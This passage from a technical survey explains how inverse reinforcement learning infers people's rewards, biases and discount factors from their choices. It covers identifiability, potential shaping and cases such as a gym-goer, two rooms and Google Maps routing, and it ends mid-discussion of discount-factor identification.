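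When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight is the person's discounted total of that feature minus the total that the model predicts. If Ana has more rested days than the model predicts, the outer loop raises the weight on rested days. Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the same rule from a different principle, *maximum entropy*, which selects the most random policy that matches the person's feature totals. According to Rawat and Rust, the maximum entropy method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took on trips left out of the training data.

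The inner loop limits how large a problem can be solved. Each step of policy iteration, its usual method, takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, so doubling the states makes the step eight times as long. The number of states grows quickly with the number of variables; six variables with ten values each make a million states. Oğuz and Bray (2026) avoid the inner loop by rewriting the planning equations, and Rawat and Rust cite speed-ups of up to a thousandfold.

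### Estimating the choice probabilities first

Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller (1993) found a shortcut. Under the softmax rule, the frequencies of two actions directly reveal the difference between their Q-values:

log [P(a|s) / P(a′|s)] = β [Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)]

Ana's frequencies give log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The observer then works out what each choice leads to if she keeps behaving as she has. An early night gives her a rested day tomorrow, weighted by 0.9, but one less film tonight. Her later evenings are the same either way, because in this example she goes to bed early equally often when rested and when tired. So 0.9w − 3 = 0.85, which again gives w = 4.27. The observer doesn't have to solve her planning problem to get this result.

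In larger problems where utility is a weighted sum of features, the observer calculates the expected discounted total of each feature once, using the estimated choice probabilities. Finding the weights is then no harder than for one-off choices.

However, errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the rewards. If a doctor has seen a rare condition only twice and prescribed the same drug both times, the raw frequencies imply an infinite preference for that drug. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira (2002) reduce such errors by using the estimated rewards to recalculate the choice probabilities, using those to re-estimate the rewards, and repeating both steps. If the process converges, it gives the same answer as maximising the likelihood of the choices with the nested loop, usually with fewer planning steps.

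### Keeping the whole distribution

A single best estimate doesn't show how uncertain the observer still is. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) therefore computes a joint probability distribution over rewards and policies. It puts one prior on the person's reward function and another on how she acts given her rewards. In the main version, the second prior is over the softmax parameter β, so the observer also learns how noisy her choices are.

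With many unknowns, there are too many candidates to list, so the computer samples them using a method called *Metropolis–Hastings*. At each step, it draws a new candidate from the prior, solves the planning problem for it and compares its likelihood with that of the current candidate. If the new candidate has the higher likelihood, the computer moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the current one. In Ana's case, a proposal to move from w = 4 to w = 6 would be accepted 15% of the time, and a proposal to move back would always be accepted. In the long run, about 86% of the steps are at w = 4 and 13% at w = 6, matching the updated probabilities in the table.

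Because this approach separates what a person wants from how reliably she pursues it, the observer can compute a policy that serves her better than her own. In Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's simulations, the computed policies scored significantly higher on the person's true rewards than her own behaviour did. They mention that the observer can also put a prior on the discount factor, but the data may not provide any information about it. Ana's evenings fit a low discount factor as well as a high one if the value of a rested day changes to match, so observing more evenings would never change the relative probability of two such combinations.

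### What a wrong model infers

All these methods produce an answer whether or not the behavioural model is right. The naïve gym-goer buys a membership, which has a reward of −1, and then goes home instead of exercising. Suppose an observer knows that going home is worth 0, doesn't know the reward b for buying, and assumes that she discounts exponentially and never makes a mistake. Going straight home would have given her 0 and buying first gave her b, so an exponential planner would do what she did only if b were at least 0. Whatever discount factor the observer tries, they wrongly conclude that she doesn't dislike buying memberships.

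Ng and Russell's rule of thumb, which favours rewards that make the observed behaviour much better than the alternatives, would set b above 0. An assistant that optimised this estimate would buy her another membership at every opportunity, each costing her 1. It would also never help her to exercise, even though she bought the first membership for that purpose.

Adding noise makes the model fit better without correcting the error. With β = 1, the softmax naïve person buys on 73% of occasions, and exercises on 27% of the occasions when she has bought. A softmax exponential model can reproduce both figures exactly. In that model, going home is her best option after buying, so her tendency to buy is explained entirely by a reward of +1 for the purchase itself. If the observer knows that the benefit of exercise is worth 30 and assumes γ = 0.9, the estimated reward for the effort is −28. The naïve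 model with the right discount function recovers the true values, −1 for buying and −16 for the effort. Both models predict her choices equally well, so the observer could not detect the mistake from the fit.

Evans and colleagues make the same point about someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A model could predict his smoking very accurately and still be wrong about what he values.

### Inferring biases along with preferences

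Evans and colleagues infer a person's biases and preferences at the same time. Each candidate model specifies the person's utilities, her beliefs about the world, her discount rate k, the noise in her choices, and whether she is consistent, naïve or sophisticated. They gave each component a uniform prior over a limited range, divided the continuous ones into a grid and calculated the probability of every combination. This is exact on the grid but quickly becomes slow as parameters are added, since ten values for each of five parameters would already mean solving 100,000 planning problems.

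They applied the method to walkers choosing where to eat. Each restaurant gave an immediate utility on arrival and a delayed utility one step later, so a place could be tempting when nearby and disappointing afterwards. According to the model, Alice, who gave in to the doughnut shop on her way to the café, was either very noisy or naïve. If she was naïve, she had to prefer the café, but not by so much that she would have resisted the doughnuts.

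Beth's longer route to the café also led past a noodle shop, which was closed. When the model allowed for the possibility that she didn't know this, it inferred that she might have wanted noodles and settled for the café, as an alternative to the explanation that she was avoiding temptation. Beliefs and preferences have to be inferred together because Beth's route is evidence that she likes noodles only if she thought the shop was open.

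In another scenario, a walker chose doughnuts on two outings and took a longer route to the café on another. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The full model gave a 0.59 probability that she preferred the café, because the detour suggested she was avoiding temptation.

Evans and colleagues put the same question to 50 people, and 54% of the answers favoured the café. They also asked 31 people to explain Alice's route and 40 to explain Beth's, without telling them what the walker knew or liked. For each route, the three most common types of explanation were also the three with the highest scores in the model. In both the people's answers and the model's scores, false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above time inconsistency, which fits only a narrow range of utilities.

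The agreement on the three outings is weak evidence. The margin of error on the 54% was 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly split, and the model's 0.59 would have been higher if the prior had made high noise less likely. More fundamentally, the walkers were invented, so there were no real preferences to check anyone's answer against. The experiments therefore show that the model interprets behaviour roughly as people do, and people may be wrong too. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

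### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

A bias can help an observer who understands it to infer preferences. Suppose the observer of the naïve gym-goer knows her discount function, the price of −1 and the benefit of 30, but not how much she dislikes the effort. She bought a membership, so the effort is no worse than −18, but she then did not exercise, so it is no milder than −15. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 who buys and exercises reveals only that the effort is no worse than about −26.

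Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied how general this effect is by simulating eight departures from perfect planning, including noise, optimism, an illusion of control, loss aversion and several forms of short-sightedness. An observer who knew the bias exactly watched 30 steps of behaviour in each of 20 randomly generated decision problems and tried to identify the right reward function among 64. For every bias except loss aversion, the observer did better at some strength of the bias than with a perfectly rational person.

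Rational behaviour is often uninformative because many rewards lead to the same best action. If a rational person always takes tea over coffee, the observer learns that she prefers tea but not by how much. A softmax chooser with β = 1 takes tea 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more than coffee, 88% if it is worth 2 more and 95% if it is worth 3 more. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems of this kind the rational person's choices reveal nothing about which candidate reward is right, while the softmax chooser's policy identifies it completely.

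A driving simulation with four possible reward functions showed a similar effect. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their rewards were, so the observer could do no better than guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The observer typically gave their true reward function a probability of about 50%, twice what guessing would give.

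The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the observer wrongly assumed that a biased person followed the ordinary softmax rule, the result could be worse than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the prior. An approximately correct model often avoided this. In many cases, an observer who had the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, still did better than one who assumed softmax. All these results come from simulated people with a single bias each, whereas real people have several at once and the observer doesn't know in advance which ones.

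### Recovering the discount function when the reward is known

One of the eight biases was a form of hyperbolic discounting, but its formula made the discount depend on the size of the future value instead of on the delay. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that formulas of this type cannot be used to recover a particular discount function from data. They developed a method for recovering one when the observer already knows the rewards.

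The method works in continuous time, where a person can change what she is doing at any moment. The observer uses the times at which she switches actions as evidence. The old action has the higher Q-value until she switches, and the new one has it afterwards, so the two must be equal at the switch. The observer looks for the discount function that minimises the sum of the squared differences between the two Q-values over all the recorded switches.

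Schultheis and colleagues use the discount function

d(t) = 1/(1 + t/c)^n

This form of hyperbolic discounting results from a constant but unknown risk that everything will end. Here n is set above 1 to keep the total value of a steady reward finite.

A simplified version of their investment task shows how switching times reveal c and n. A person can spend each dollar of income for a reward of 1 or invest it and receive interest at a rate i for as long as the account lasts. At time t, a steady reward of 1 per year is worth (c + t)/(n − 1) to her, so investing a dollar is worth i(c + t)/(n − 1). She spends at first and begins to invest when this reaches 1, at

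t = (n − 1)/i − c

If the interest rate is 10%, she would switch after 5 years whether c = 5 and n = 2 or c = 15 and n = 3, so the observer cannot tell from that choice which pair is correct. At an interest rate of 5%, she would switch after 15 years in the first case and 25 in the second, so observing her at both rates would distinguish the two.

In the actual task, the interest rate varies randomly and the account has a maximum balance, so there is no such formula. Schultheis and colleagues trained one neural network to approximate the value of each state at each time, and another to estimate how that value changes with c and n. They tested the method on simulated switches with some noise added to their times. The switches came from the investment task and from a task where a point moves along a line towards a small nearby reward or a large distant one. In both tasks, the mismatch between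 Q-values was lowest near the true c and n, and the direction of steepest improvement mostly pointed towards them.

These tests are encouraging, but they use no human data, and the simulated people behaved exactly as the method assumes. Each person measures delay from a fixed starting time, so her plans are time consistent. Schultheis and colleagues call her move from spending to investing a preference reversal, but she could have predicted it from the beginning. The method would need a different behavioural model for a naïve person who measures every delay from the present.

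### Estimators for large problems

Several estimators from 2025 and 2026 use statistical learning from recorded states and actions instead of solving the planning problem. Many reward functions fit the same choices, so each estimator also needs a restriction or *normalisation*, an assumption that selects one of these functions.

Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt's estimator (2025) follows Hotz and Miller but learns the discounted feature totals from recorded transitions, without a model of how states change. Its basic version requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. GLADIUS (2025) trains two neural networks, one for Q and one for the expected value of the next state, and obtains the reward by subtraction. It requires the observer to know the reward of one *anchor action* in every state. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on readers of serial fiction,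 where the state includes the text of the chapters. That work normalises the reward by assuming that a reader who gives up the story receives 0 from then on, which is easier to defend than most normalisations.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) allows a wider choice. The observer needs to know only the average reward in each state under some reference policy μ, which may or may not be a single anchor action. If g(s) is that average, the method has three steps:

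1. Estimate the choice probabilities P(a|s) with any classifier and take their logarithms.
2. Use regression to find the Q-function that satisfies Q(s,a) = log P(a|s) − g(s) + γ × the expected value of Q in the next state under μ.
3. Set r(s,a) to Q(s,a) minus the average of Q(s,a) under μ, plus g(s).

Suppose the observer assumes that Ana's early nights always have a reward of 0. The first step gives log 0.7 = −0.36 for early nights and log 0.3 = −1.20 for late ones. The second gives Q-values of −3.57 and −4.41, and the third gives late nights a reward of −0.85. These rewards reproduce her choices perfectly, but they make films look unpleasant, because fixing the reward for early nights at 0 excludes the value of being rested.

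In simulations with 200 trajectories and a rarely chosen anchor action, the method had a mean squared error of 0.91, compared with 2.60 for an earlier method that learned only from the anchor action. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor action, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. The advantage grew with the number of actions, because the anchor then appears less often in the data.

Some questions, such as which of two policies is better in the same environment, can be answered without normalisation. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that the logarithm of the choice probabilities can replace the reward in such comparisons. For Ana, always going to bed early is worth −0.357/(1 − 0.9) = −3.57 by this measure, and always staying up is worth −12.04, a difference of 8.47. The rewards estimated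 earlier, 3 for a film and 4.27 for a rested day, give the same difference. The replacement would fail if her environment changed, for instance if she could sleep in after a late night. The paper also provides confidence intervals, which flexible IRL methods have generally lacked.

The last two methods take the discount factor as given and assume that the person discounts exponentially and follows the softmax rule. Learning from recorded transitions also assumes that the person knows how the world works, which rules out someone like Beth, who may have thought that a closed shop was open. More data would not correct these assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that some reward function explains any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so both methods would fit the gym-goer's choices perfectly and still get her preferences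 wrong.

### Routes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes inferring rewards from 110 million trips on a road network with 200 million states. The largest reward model had 360 million parameters. Training took 1.4 years of GPU time, spread over a large cluster.

The engineers made this feasible by training a separate model for each region and merging stretches of road where a driver has no choice to make. They also shortened the planning step. Their algorithm applies the softmax model to the next few turns, then assumes the driver takes the best route for the rest of the way. With ten steps of softmax planning, it gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the standard maximum-entropy method. The engineers suggest people may plan similarly, considering many options nearby and only a rough route beyond.

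The 16 to 24% improvement in route quality is relative to a hand-tuned system that adds penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to the predicted travel time. Quality means how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, this rose from about 43% to 50% of trips. The choice of IRL algorithm made little difference, since the new one was only 0.4% better than the next best for driving and 0.2% better for two-wheelers. Giving every road segment its own parameter helped much more, raising exact matches for driving in nine test cities from 45.5% with a simple linear reward to 49.3%.

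These figures show that IRL can predict routes on a very large scale, but they don't show that it recovered what travellers want. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some of them were probably following its suggestions. The model also has no discounting, so the study provides no evidence about time preference. The engineers acknowledge that some of the learned rewards do not reflect true preferences. For example, the map wrongly marked a road in Nottingham as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. This reward improved the recommended routes by compensating for the error in the map.

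## Checking what behaviour reveals when the discount is known

Suppose a person follows the softmax rule and discounts exponentially, and an observer wants to infer her reward function from her behaviour. The observer knows her discount factor, the noise in her choices and the effect of every action, and has watched her long enough to know the exact probability of each action in each state. Her reward function is *identifiable* if no other reward function would produce these probabilities, and *partially identifiable* if the probabilities only narrow it down to a set of reward functions.

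### What softmax behaviour determines

With the smoothed value function V, the softmax rule is equivalent to

log P(a|s) = β[Q(s,a) − V(s)]

As in Hotz and Miller's shortcut, the choice probabilities reveal only how much better one action is than another in the same state, not how good either of them is. To get from Q to the reward, the observer replaces Q(s,a) with r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], where E is the average over the possible next states, and rearranges:

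r(s,a) = (1/β) log P(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The data give the first term but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the observer can use any function of the state as V, and that each choice gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed behaviour. If the observer replaces V with V − h, the reward becomes

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

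This change is *potential shaping*, and h is the potential. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999 to speed up reinforcement learning without changing the best policy. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) extends it to softmax behaviour and shows that shaping lowers V(s) and every Q(s,a) by h(s). Since h(s) is the same for every action in a state, the action probabilities don't change. Together with Cao and colleagues' theorem, this means two rewards produce the same softmax behaviour in the same environment exactly when they differ by potential shaping.

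Shaping has no effect on choices because the terms it adds cancel along any history, leaving only γ^T h(s_T) − h(s₀) after T steps, where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. Behaviour therefore determines the difference in return between any two courses of action that start in the same state, end in the same state and take the same time. It does not determine how much better it is to end in one state than in another.

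Counting unknowns and equations gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward function has nk unknown values. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so each state gives only k − 1 independent equations, or n(k − 1) in total. That leaves n unknowns, one value of h for each state. On a grid with 100 squares and four actions, the observer has 300 equations for 400 rewards. One of the 100 remaining unknowns is harmless, because adding the same number to h everywhere changes every reward by the same amount.

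### Two rooms

Suppose a person can be in room A or room B, and at each step she either stays or switches. Her discount factor is 0.9. She gets a reward of 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else. Shaping this reward with h(A) = 0 and h(B) = −5 gives very different numbers:

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | −4.5 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 1.5 |
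| Switch from B to A | 0 | 5 |

With either reward, the best plan is to go to B and stay there. The softmax probabilities are also identical. At β = 1 she switches from A to B 67% of the time and stays in B 84% of the time. The shaped reward gives a large immediate gain for leaving B, but at γ = 0.9 the loss from coming back cancels that gain exactly.

Suppose an assistant learns the shaped reward and plans with γ = 0.5. Leaving B and staying in A is worth 5, while staying in B for ever is worth only 1.5/(1 − 0.5) = 3. From A, going to B and staying there is worth −4.5 + 0.5 × 3 = −3, so it is better to stay in A. The assistant therefore advises her to leave B and stay in A, where her true reward is always 0. With the true reward, the best plan at γ = 0.5 is still to go to B and stay. Planning with the shaped reward leads to the right advice only for discount factors above 0.75.

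A change in the environment can do as much damage, even if the discount factor stays at 0.9. Suppose someone locks the door while she is in B, so trying to switch leaves her there. The shaped reward still gives 5 for each attempt, so the assistant would have her try the door for ever. Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping avoids this because it uses the actual next state, which would reduce the reward for a failed attempt to 0.5. An observer with only one estimated number for each state and action cannot make that correction.

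Some predictions don't depend on which reward function the observer picks. If someone offers her a payment of 2 each time she stays in A, the observer can add 2 to the reward for that action in both functions. The functions still differ only by the same shaping, so they predict the same response. Rawat and Rust mention work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues that identifies important classes of such predictions.

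If the observer sets V to 0 everywhere and β to 1, the reward becomes log P(a|s), which van der Laan and colleagues use to compare policies. Both rooms are then equally good, so the person has no reason to look ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume the person is short-sighted in this way.

### Knowing the reward of one action in each state

In 2002 the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved that a known anchor action in every state, which GLADIUS requires, identifies the whole reward function. Kang sets out the proof in steps. If the anchor action has a reward of 0 and β = 1, the softmax rule gives

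V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log P(anchor|s)

where E is the average over the states that the anchor action can lead to. This is one equation for each state, with one unknown for each state, and discounting ensures that it has exactly one solution. The values of V then give the Q-values and the rewards.

In the two-room example, suppose the observer knows that switching always has a reward of 0. Then V(A) = 0.9V(B) + 0.408 and V(B) = 0.9V(A) + 1.856, so V(A) = 10.94 and V(B) = 11.70. The reward for staying in B is log 0.84 + 11.70 − 0.9 × 11.70 = 1, which is correct. The same calculation gives 0 for staying in A.

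Assuming that staying has a reward of 0 would be just as natural, since it involves doing nothing. This is wrong for room B, and the estimates become 9 for switching from A to B and −10 for switching back. These estimates fit her behaviour perfectly, but if someone locked the door while she was in A, they would predict that she tries it more than 99.9% of the time, although trying and staying would in fact be equally good for her.

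Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can explain. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor leads to wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions. Both descriptions are correct. Because an anchor fits any behaviour, no behaviour in the original environment can reveal that it is wrong, so the observer needs outside evidence, such as the actual price of an action.

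### Restricting the form of the reward

An observer can also assume that the reward follows a formula with few unknown numbers, such as a weighted sum of a journey's time and cost. If there are fewer unknowns than the n(k − 1) equations, the data may determine all the unknowns. The data may also show that the formula is wrong, which is an advantage over assuming an anchor action.

In the two-room example, suppose the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the room and not on the action. The only reason to choose one action over the other would then be the room it leads to, so the person would choose B equally often from either room. But she chooses B 67% of the time from A and 84% from B, so no reward of this form fits her behaviour.

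Even when a reward of this form fits, it may not be the only one. Cao and colleagues give a condition for identifying the reward when each action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. Call two states linked if the person can reach both in one step from the same state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of such links connect all the states. In the two rooms, she can reach either room from A, so the condition holds. If she had to alternate between the rooms whatever she did, the observer could add 1 to the reward in one room and subtract 1/0.9 from the reward in the other, and the new reward would still fit her behaviour.

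This remedy works only if the formula is right. Data can rule out a formula that doesn't fit, but a wrong formula may fit well enough to go undetected.

### Watching the person in two environments

A third option is to observe the same reward function at work under different conditions. Each environment gives its own expression for the reward, with its own value function. The two expressions must be equal, so for every state and action

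V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] − V₂(s) + γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)] = (1/β) log [P₂(a|s)/P₁(a|s)]

The observer knows the right-hand side, so there are nk equations and 2n unknowns, which are the values of each state in each of the two environments. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough. The observer cannot determine the constant, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes behaviour.

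Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check. Let T₁(a) be the table of transition probabilities for action a in the first environment, T₂(a) the table for the second, and I the identity matrix. For each action, write the block

[ I − γ₁T₁(a)   I − γ₂T₂(a) ]

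and stack the blocks for all the actions into one matrix. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. In words, the equations must contain 2n − 1 independent pieces of information, one fewer than the number of unknowns.

The environments can also be identical if the person acts in them under two different known discount factors. The differences T(a₁) − T(a), stacked for every other action a, must then form a matrix of rank n − 1, which means that the actions must lead to sufficiently different places. The two rooms satisfy this condition because staying and switching lead to different rooms, so the difference has rank 1. If the person also acted with a discount factor of 0.5, she would stay in B 79% of the time under the true reward but only 29% of the time under the shaped one.

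In practice, the observer has to estimate the probabilities, and small errors in the estimates can produce large errors in the inferred values. Suppose the second environment differs from the first only in that the door sticks on 1% of attempts. The rank condition holds, but the observer has to infer the difference in value between the rooms from a very small change in behaviour, so an error in the measured log-probabilities produces an error more than a hundred times as large in that difference.

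Errors in the transition tables can also make the rank look higher than it is, so Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin. If each table is accurate to within ε, the second-smallest singular value of the matrix must exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. This singular value measures how close the equations are to losing another independent piece of information. With four actions (k = 4), a larger discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025. Halving ε takes roughly four times as many observations.

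In simulations on a grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward from two simulated people whose moves went astray at different rates, and also from two with different discount factors. Real people rarely allow such clean comparisons, because two people with different discount factors must want exactly the same things and the observer must know both discount factors. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one person as her environment changes, which requires her reward to stay the same and her behaviour to adapt fully to each change.

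A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. If the person in the two rooms knows that everything ends after a certain step, her last choice depends only on the immediate rewards, while the choice before it also depends on which room is better for the last step. Cao and colleagues prove that one person's behaviour before a deadline can identify a reward function up to an added constant, if the rewards don't change over time. The observer must also know the deadline and the reward, if any, for each final state, and the actions must allow enough different routes through the states.

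### What no number of environments can reveal

Some parts of a person's situation, such as the weather, change regardless of what she does. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes a variable of this kind, which depends only on its own past, observing her behaviour in any number of environments is not enough to identify the reward. For example, an extra reward of 5 on every sunny day would never affect her choices, because she would get it whatever she did.

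An observer may still be able to predict her behaviour. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for when every reward that fits the observed environments also yields the right policy in a new one. They tested it on the same grid, with wind blowing in one of four directions. Four environments with different wind patterns were enough to find the best policy for any other pattern, although the reward remained unidentified.

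In a model of a firm's investment decisions, productivity was the variable outside the firm's control. The model had 400 states, and two environments gave a rank of 552 instead of the required 799. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment. With these three features, the equations determined the reward exactly, including the constant, because no combination of the features is constant.

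Good predictions are enough for an assistant only if it has no more control over such variables than the person has. An assistant that could offer her a job in a sunnier city would need to know how much she likes sunshine, and it cannot learn that from her behaviour in a place where she cannot change the weather.

### Attitude to risk

An observer who knows every reward may still not know how the person feels about risk. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) study a person who maximises the expected value of U(total reward), where U is an increasing function. She cares only about the average total if U is a straight line, and avoids risk if U flattens out at higher totals. They assume she always takes the best action and does not discount.

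Suppose she chooses €50 for certain over a 50% chance of €150. On a scale where U(0) = 0 and U(150) = 1, this shows only that U(50) is at least 0.5, so it could be 0.6 or 0.8. With a 70% chance of €150 instead, she would take the gamble if U(50) were 0.6 and refuse it if U(50) were 0.8. Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that two utility functions that fit the same behaviour can have entirely different best policies once the rewards or transition probabilities change. When outcomes involve no chance, behaviour reveals nothing about U.

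Observing more environments helps here too. If the observer knew all of her best policies for every possible set of rewards and transition probabilities, they could determine U completely. For example, they could raise the chance of winning €150 until she was willing to switch from the certain €50. If she switched at 65%, then U(50) = 0.65. The theorem requires an unlimited number of environments because each comparison gives only one point on the curve U.

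This model also predicts that people's choices depend on how much they have already won. Someone who has won €1,000 may take a gamble that she would refuse if she had won nothing. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each point in a small decision problem, and ten people's answers depended on their winnings so far. The sample is tiny, but an observer who left past winnings out of the state would have misread most of these people. Lazzati and Metelli leave open the harder problem of learning the reward and U together.

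### When the behavioural model is unknown

All these remedies assume that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into choices. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) explains why some such assumption is necessary. It calls the model of how rewards become choices a *planner*. The observer has to find a planner and a reward that together produce the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation.

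Take Evans and colleagues' example of the man who smokes every day but wants to quit. The observer would like to find the pair that consists of his wish to quit and his weakness of will. Several other pairs produce exactly the same behaviour:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever he does in each situation, 0 for anything else |
| Always takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever he does in each situation, 0 for anything else |
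| Ignores the reward and follows his actual policy | 0 for everything |

Depending on the pair, he is perfectly rational, perfectly perverse or completely indifferent. More data cannot show which pair is right, because they all predict the same behaviour in everything he would ever do.

A simplicity prior, like the one in Sezener's framework, might seem to solve the problem by favouring the pair with the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in three steps that it does not:

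1. Anyone who has a pair can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward. This takes only a few extra lines of code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Anyone who has the policy can construct each pair in the table with a few extra lines. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. The true pair contains the policy and also specifies which actions are mistakes. This extra information probably makes it more complex.

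Suppose the policy takes a million bits to describe, each pair in the table takes 50 bits more than that, and the true pair takes 1,000 more. The simplicity prior would then make each pair in the table 2^950 times as probable as the true one. The true pair also has a mirror image, in which the man wants the opposite of what he really wants and his planner reverses every reward before using it. The mirror image takes only a few more bits to describe than the true pair, so the prior would barely favour the true one.

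The third step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first two up to a constant number of bits but argue for the third informally. The shortest description of a person's policy might consist of what they want and how they pursue it, in which case the true pair would need little extra information. But by the first two steps, the true pair would still be at best about as simple as the pairs in the table. The constants also depend on the programming language, so a designer could choose a language in which the true pair is the shortest, but they would already have to know which pairs are reasonable.

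Another reply is to judge a reward by both its simplicity and how well the person achieves it. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a rule of this kind, which favours goals that are simple to describe but that few simple programs would achieve as well as the person does. Under this rule, a strong chess player seems to want to win, because winning is a simple goal and very few simple programs play as well. Playing the exact moves the player made is not a simple goal, and losing is a goal that almost any program would achieve better. The rule excludes the degenerate pairs, but only by assuming that people are good at getting what they want, so it might well imply that the smoker wants to smoke.

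An observer could also learn the planner from tasks where the reward is known, such as games played for money, then use that planner to infer the reward in other tasks. This assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) used simulated people to test the general approach of learning the planner. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the errors from approximating it with a neural network outweighed the gain.

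Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which specify what counts as a preference or a mistake. One example is the assumption that people who regret an action usually acted against their preferences. What the smoker says about wanting to quit does not solve the problem by itself, because speech is behaviour too, and each pair in the table also accounts for everything he says. His words are evidence of his preferences only if the observer assumes that people who say such things usually mean them. Brain scans could show how he reaches his decisions, but someone would still have to decide which processes in his brain represent what he wants.

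## Checking whether the discount itself can be recovered

Most methods for inferring rewards take the discount factor as given. Abbring and Daljord (2020) note in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* that economists usually fix it at a plausible value such as 0.95, although estimates vary substantially between populations and kinds of choice. To learn the discount factor from behaviour, an observer has to separate its effect from that of the rewards.

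### Impatience or a smaller reward

A choice about a delayed reward reveals only the product of the discount and the reward. A reward of 10 at γ = 0.9 and a reward of 15 at γ = 0.6 are both worth 9 after one step, so a person with either pair would give up the same amount for it. A two-step delay distinguishes the pairs, because the first reward is then worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and the second 0.6² × 15 = 5.4.

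This works only if the reward is the same at both dates. Suppose the reward is an ice cream and the weather is getting warmer. A person with γ = 0.6 who values it at 15 after one step and 22.5 after two would again have discounted values of 9 and 8.1. In general, someone with discount function d(t) and a constant reward u makes the same plan as someone who discounts exponentially and gets a reward of u × d(t)/γ^t at date t. A hyperbolic pattern in a single set of plans may therefore come from rewards that depend on the date.

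An observer who sees a preference reversal can rule out exponential discounting with rewards that depend on the date, unless the person's utility function itself changed in the meantime. Take the person who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives. Suppose she discounts exponentially, and the $100 is worth u₃₀ to her on day 30 and the $110 is worth u₃₁ on day 31. She would compare γ³⁰u₃₀ with γ³¹u₃₁ at the start and u₃₀ with γu₃₁ on day 30. These comparisons differ only by a common factor of γ³⁰, so her preference could not reverse.

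An observer who puts no restrictions on the rewards cannot infer the discount factor γ from a person's series of decisions. With β = 1, the reward log P(a|s) gives the person no reason to look ahead, so it reproduces her behaviour exactly at every discount factor. Rust proved in 1994 that choices alone do not identify the discount factor, and Magnac and Thesmar extended the result in 2002. If the observer fixes the reward of one action in each state, exactly one reward function fits the behaviour for each value of γ.

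### Changes that affect only the future

Abbring and Daljord study *exclusion restrictions*, which are assumptions that some feature of a person's situation affects her future rewards but not her present one. One of their examples is an American drug insurance scheme whose members paid 25% of their yearly costs between $275 and $2,510, and all of their costs from $2,510 to $5,726. Members who ignored the future would cut back only after reaching $2,510, while those who looked ahead would cut back earlier if they were close to $2,510 late in the year. If a prescription benefits a member equally at two spending levels below $2,510, any difference in how often she fills it must come from what she expects to pay later.

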